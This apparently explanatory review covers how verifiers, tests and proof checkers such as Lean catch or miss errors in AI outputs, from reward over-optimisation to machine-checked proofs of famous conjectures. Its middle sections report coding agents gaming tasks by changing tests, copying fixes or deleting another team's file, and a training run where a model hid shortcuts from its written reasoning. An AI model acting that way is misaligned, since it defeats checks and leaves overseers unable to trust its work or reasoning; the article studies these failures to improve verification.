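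More training data for the verifier helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain was roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons in the verifier's training data, and K, which corresponds to d², limits how far optimisation may move the generator. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger K risks over-optimisation. Both studies used a model in place of people, so the results don't show how well the true scores matched human judgment.

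### Training with imperfect tests

Training on accepted outputs can teach a generator the verifier's mistakes. Rao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer accepted solutions to rejected ones. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 17.9% to 21.7% when they sampled two solutions per problem. Sampling 16 produced three times as many training pairs but raised the score only to 20.7%. They attribute the smaller gain to both false positives and the difficulty of learning from solutions that the model would rarely write.

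A more direct experiment found less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks and changed only the tests that determined the reward. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other had to pass about a hundred newer ones. Zhang specified the main analysis in advance and repeated the training five times for each copy.

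The weaker tests inflated the first copy's reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the accepted programs that failed the newer tests were definitely wrong. On new tasks, the second copy scored only 0.20 points higher than the first, and the data were compatible with a true difference of at most about 0.75 points. Wrong programs that the weaker tests accepted were already common at the start of training and did not become more common. The untrained model made the same kinds of errors, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests.

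This result is reassuring, but it covers only 400 training steps and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. More capable agents have more ways to exploit a check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that can earn a reward by finding the original fix online, reading it in the project's history or changing the tests. A copied fix may be correct, so better tests of the finished program would not reveal how the agent obtained it.

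Current models vary widely in how often they do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results of a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched in December 2026. In 25 scenarios, each with variants that ran five times, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and a check that measured only free space would have passed this result.

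### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Training can also change what a model reveals to the people who monitor it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's safety report:

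| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms | Down 61% |
| Solutions with features typical of shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. The result comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. At the end of that run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it had become less reliable as evidence but was still useful. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

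Such accidents can be hard to prevent. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning), Redwood Research discusses a similar error that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on monitoring this reasoning, which limits the immediate damage.

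Misleading reasoning can also appear without a penalty aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, some models learned to game their tests while their reasoning described an honest attempt. Perhaps the penalty preserved the original model's honest-sounding reasoning while the reward changed what the model did. Developers often use KL penalties to limit over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier.

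### Limiting retries and leaving tasks unanswered

The simplest protection is to cap the number of attempts. For the impossible task, a cap of three lowers the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 65% to 27%. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that on hard prompts, the risk of accepting a bad answer grows with the number of candidates. But a cap also loses some right answers. In the mixed-difficulty example, stopping after three attempts leaves seven of every 100 tasks unanswered, and further attempts would have solved about four of them.

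Leaving a task unanswered makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than none, but it can greatly reduce the number of tasks solved if there is no second attempt. Iyengar found that a coding agent's first patch resolved 32.5% of a set of real software issues. When the system withheld patches that a model verifier scored below 0.5, it resolved only 25.1%, because the verifier also rejected good patches. The best approach was to use no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

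Using more judges is not a reliable alternative. On competition maths, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and made almost no difference to overall success. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and with 64 candidates the extra verdicts raised success by 4.8 points.

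### New tests and a final check outside training

Developers can also use held-out tests, which the generator never sees and which don't affect its reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows up to three tests for each programming problem and hides the rest. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is wrong, but the model may have simply made a mistake rather than gamed the tests. The paper therefore also looks for signs of gaming, such as answers copied directly from the visible tests.

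Hidden tests need protection from the agent's code as well. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, runs that code without permission to change the reward. It gives no credit if some tests fail to run. When the official tests are public, it adds altered versions whose expected results the agent has never seen.

When a wrong output passes the check, developers can add a test for it or train the verifier on it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for wrong patches that pass the tests and found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in one current coding benchmark and 2 of 62 in another. For 290 of 324 confirmed wrong fixes in one training set, the researchers produced a new test that the correct patch passed and the wrong one failed. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) automates part of the search with a verifier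 that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs.

These repairs cover only the failures that someone has found, and a new generator may fail in other ways. They also don't necessarily make the generator more capable. In Zhang's experiment, the stronger tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved results on new tasks.

For this reason it helps to keep a final check out of training, much as OpenAI separates the verifiers it trains with from its deployed code reviewer. The final check can then catch faults that the generator has learned to hide from the other checks. But developers can weaken the final check even if they never use it as a reward. Suppose a company runs it on each new version of a model, retrains after every failure and releases the first version that passes. If retraining never fixes the fault and the check passes 10% of faulty versions, a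 faulty version will pass within ten rounds 65% of the time, just as with retries on a single task. The company can lower this risk by finding the cause of each failure before retraining, and by saving some tests to use only once, at the end.

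## Mathematical proofs as a test of the rival arrangements

A sound checker can verify formal proofs, but proofs in ordinary language depend on a judge that can make mistakes. Mathematics is useful for comparing verification arrangements because developers have tried several of them on both kinds of proof.

Experiments with maths problems usually grade only the final answer. A model asked for the largest value of an expression can try a few numbers, guess 12 and be right without proving anything. A proof that there are infinitely many primes has no final answer to compare with a key, so a judge has to read the argument, and one invalid step can ruin it.

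### Accepting a proof after five clean reviews

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used prompts alone to turn general-purpose models into both solver and verifier:

1. **Solve.** The model writes a proof. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer and tell it to present partial results instead of hiding gaps.
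2. **Improve.** The model reviews and extends its work. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 thinking tokens in the first step, so this gives it a second allowance.
3. **Verify.** Under new instructions, the model checks every step and lists the faults without repairing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
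4. **Review the report.** In this optional step, the model removes faults that aren't real.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the proof and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a criticism, it can make the passage clearer.
6. **Accept or reject.** The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

If the verifier overlooks a certain error 30% of the time, independently in each review, all five reviews will overlook it only 0.24% of the time. But a correct proof with a 95% chance of passing one review has only a 77% chance of passing all five. Retries weaken the rule. If the generator submits 100 drafts with that error, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass all five reviews. Five reviews are also no better than one if the verifier never recognises the error.

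The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions, had given the same models a best-of-32 test, in which each model wrote 32 solutions and chose one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena also found that the pipeline raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5% on a 2025 contest for university students.

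The gains are large, but they don't measure the value of verification alone. The best-of-32 models had to select their own best proof, and Jain found that models select poorly even among short numerical answers. The pipeline also added revision, a second thinking allowance and repeated runs. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rate, but their impression was that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind.

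### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do what Huang and Yang had done with prompts. They began with the verifier. Experts scored model-written proofs of competition problems, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier wrote an analysis and predicted the score:

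reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier can earn this reward in full by scoring a flawed proof 0 and reporting a fault that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, on experts' ratings of the analyses, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's rating, so a correct score justified by a nonexistent fault no longer earned much. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The second verifier produced these ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

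The generator had a different weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward therefore covered both parts:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m rates whether the faults in the self-assessment are real. If m is 1, these are the possible rewards for some typical responses:

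| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The generator always receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the highest reward for repairing it. This encourages it to look for flaws before it finishes.

Since s comes from the verifier, a flawed proof that the verifier scores as correct also earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on new proofs so that it would keep up with the improving generator. In the last two rounds, the labels came entirely from models. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and further model calls checked the faults it reported. A proof received a low label if enough analyses gave that score and had their findings confirmed, and a label of 1 if no faults were confirmed. These labels agreed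 well with experts' judgments in spot checks. But a flawed proof receives a label of 1 if every analysis misses its errors, and training on that label would reinforce the verifier's mistake.

For the hardest problems, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in all. In each round, the system paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferring those that reported faults, and the model wrote a revision for every pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 analyses. If the analyses were independent, a flawed proof with a 90% chance of passing each one would pass all 64 about 0.1% of the time, but a correct proof with a 99% chance would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

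Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

On problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is stronger evidence of self-verification than the contest scores, because a model can score well without being able to tell its good proofs from its bad ones. The contest scores also relied on a large search that used a great deal of computation, so they don't show how much training the model to assess itself contributed.

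### Aletheia and the separation of roles

Research problems, unlike contest problems, are not always known to have a solution, so a system working on them also needs to recognise when it has failed. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, which run in a repeating cycle. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it runs on Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system, and can search the web to check theorems and avoid inventing references. Searching gives it evidence that it could not get by only rereading the proof.

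*QED* (2026), which describes an open-source system with a similar division, explains that a designer might separate the roles because reasoning can become circular when the prover and verifier share a context. A verifier that has read the prover's argument for a doubtful step may accept the step because of that argument. It is less clear how much a fresh context helps, since it made little difference by itself in Song Tae-Eun's experiment with planted errors.

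According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia autonomously resolved four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and resolved a generalised version of another with human help. It also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had answered but not yet published. FirstProof is the better test of finding a proof because the model couldn't look up the solutions, whereas old open problems sometimes have forgotten ones. Of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Terence Tao tracked, 14 were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A verifier that judges only whether a proof is correct can't detect that the solution was already published.

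QED reports a rare measurement of a model verifier on research problems. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the system wrote 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields agreed that all 17 were correct. The paper calls this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but the denominator is the number of accepted proofs, so the figure corresponds to a precision of 100%. With only 17 accepted proofs, the result is compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. It also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

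### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A core program called the kernel checks that each proof follows from the axioms and definitions by the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory do the same exhaustive check by hand, but there are too many steps.

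This level of detail can expose faults that readers miss. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) translated the main results of a number theory paper into Lean and found many errors and omissions in the original proofs, all of which Tan addressed. However, formal proofs are long and hard to read. Huang and Yang chose ordinary language partly so that mathematicians could follow and build on the arguments.

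Lean's soundness depends on its kernel having no relevant bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, reports that the proof exploited a kernel bug and also got past Nanoda, a separately written checker. Even separate programs can therefore miss the same error. Lean's developers responded by strengthening the kernel and adding others. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision, and a version of it in another programming language meant to guard against faults in Lean's compiler. Kernels accept false proofs much less often than model judges make mistakes, and a developer can recheck any proof with several kernels.

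### Feedback on an unfinished formal proof

Lean can also check a proof while a model is still writing it. A proof is often written as a series of commands called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with simpler ones. After every tactic, Lean either reports an error or lists the goals that remain. A search over partial proofs can use this output to decide which proofs to extend.

A model can also plan from the top down by breaking a theorem into smaller claims and marking each unproved one with the word `sorry`. Lean checks whether the claims together imply the theorem before the model has proved any of them. The model can then work on one gap at a time and keep the parts that already pass. The proof counts as complete only when no `sorry` remains.

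But a valid step can still produce goals that can't be proved. Suppose x and y are both negative, and the model has to prove that xy ≥ 0. Lean's library contains a theorem that the product of two numbers is at least zero if both numbers are. The model can apply it, and Lean will replace the goal with two new ones, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The step is valid, but both new goals are false, so the model has to go back and use the rule for two negative numbers.

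A search therefore still needs a way to choose among valid steps. A wrong choice can waste effort or lose a promising route, but it can't get a false theorem accepted. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, trained with Lean in this way. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes how AlphaProof combined reinforcement learning with the checker to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO. A specialised geometry system supplied part of that result.

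### The machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest and driven by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. Agents exchanged messages within their groups, and the researchers used OpenAI's Codex tool to collect the most useful intermediate results and pass them on. The proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started.

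GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean and check it. For the project as a whole, Lean was therefore a post-hoc check. It could give feedback on parts of the formal version during those 17 hours, but OpenAI's account of the search does not mention Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The permanent and the determinant are quantities calculated from a square table of numbers using similar formulas. The determinant needs relatively few additions and multiplications, but the proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports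 that Anthropic's model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers checking a proof in Lean a much higher standard than journals normally require.

The next day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path along its edges, with the number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who works on such problems, accepted the result without reading the proof because it had a Lean certificate. Nobody could verify the result by building the shape and counting the steps.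 Huiberts reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest counterexample has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

Mathematicians now put considerable weight on machine-checked proofs, as a recent example shows. In December, OpenAI published two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns when a four-dimensional shape is really a sphere. Only one had a Lean proof. The other used methods that Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, had helped to develop. Morrison joked that without a Lean version it might be "nonsense", and invited others to help formalise it. One checked disproof is enough to show that the conjecture is false, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the second argument.

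### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must decide whether that statement matches the theorem they care about. According to OpenAI, the difficulty in the Navier–Stokes result, for example, was to make the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, instead of putting in an infinite force by hand. If the formal statement omitted the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean could accept a correct proof of the much easier claim that an infinite force can cause a breakdown.

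Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean, using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the definition because the statement is meaningful, though false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

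In October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. The code was correct, but a reader who saw that the paper came "with Lean" could easily have thought that the check covered everything. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a smaller case, in which a website audited its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site had overstated what they proved.

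Reading a theorem's statement can take far less work than reading its proof. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean's main library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust one written by the model. Other statements take a lot of work to formalize. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the library.

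A model that compares the formal statement with the printed one can make mistakes, as with any model used as a judge. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said roughly that 3SAT puzzles always take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one it had announced. In Anthropic's case, other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof compared it with the printed version. The kernel checks the formal theorem without relying on this comparison, but confidence that the two versions match depends on it.

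A mismatch between the Lean version and the ordinary one also doesn't show that the printed theorem is false. It means only that part of the argument still needs another check. Aaronson complains that critics treat slight differences between the two as if they refuted the result.

### How the arrangements fit together

The successful systems combine arrangements that people often present as rivals:

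| System | How it finds and repairs faults | What decides acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | The same model reports faults under separate instructions, then revises | Five clean reviews |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The model assesses its own proof, and further calls guide revisions | Up to 64 clean reviews |
| Aletheia | A verifier and a reviser work on the generator's proof, with web search | The verifier |
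| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system | Agents exchange and build on intermediate results | Lean, once people are satisfied with the statement |

A verifier's fault report can be useful even if some of its complaints are wrong, because the generator can ignore those. Accepting a wrong proof does more harm, so both natural-language pipelines require repeated clean reviews before they accept a proof. Lean's final check is much more reliable, so the earlier stages can use fallible judges and try unlikely ideas without risking a false theorem at the end.

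None of these cases is a controlled comparison of the arrangements, because they used different models, problems and amounts of computation. Huang and Yang's pipeline could revise its proofs and run repeatedly, while their baseline could not. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the disproof took or how much people guided it. Famous successes are also a selected sample, since failed searches are rarely published. The cases show that these combinations can produce correct proofs of very hard theorems, but not which parts were necessary or whether a simpler combination would have done as well for the same money.
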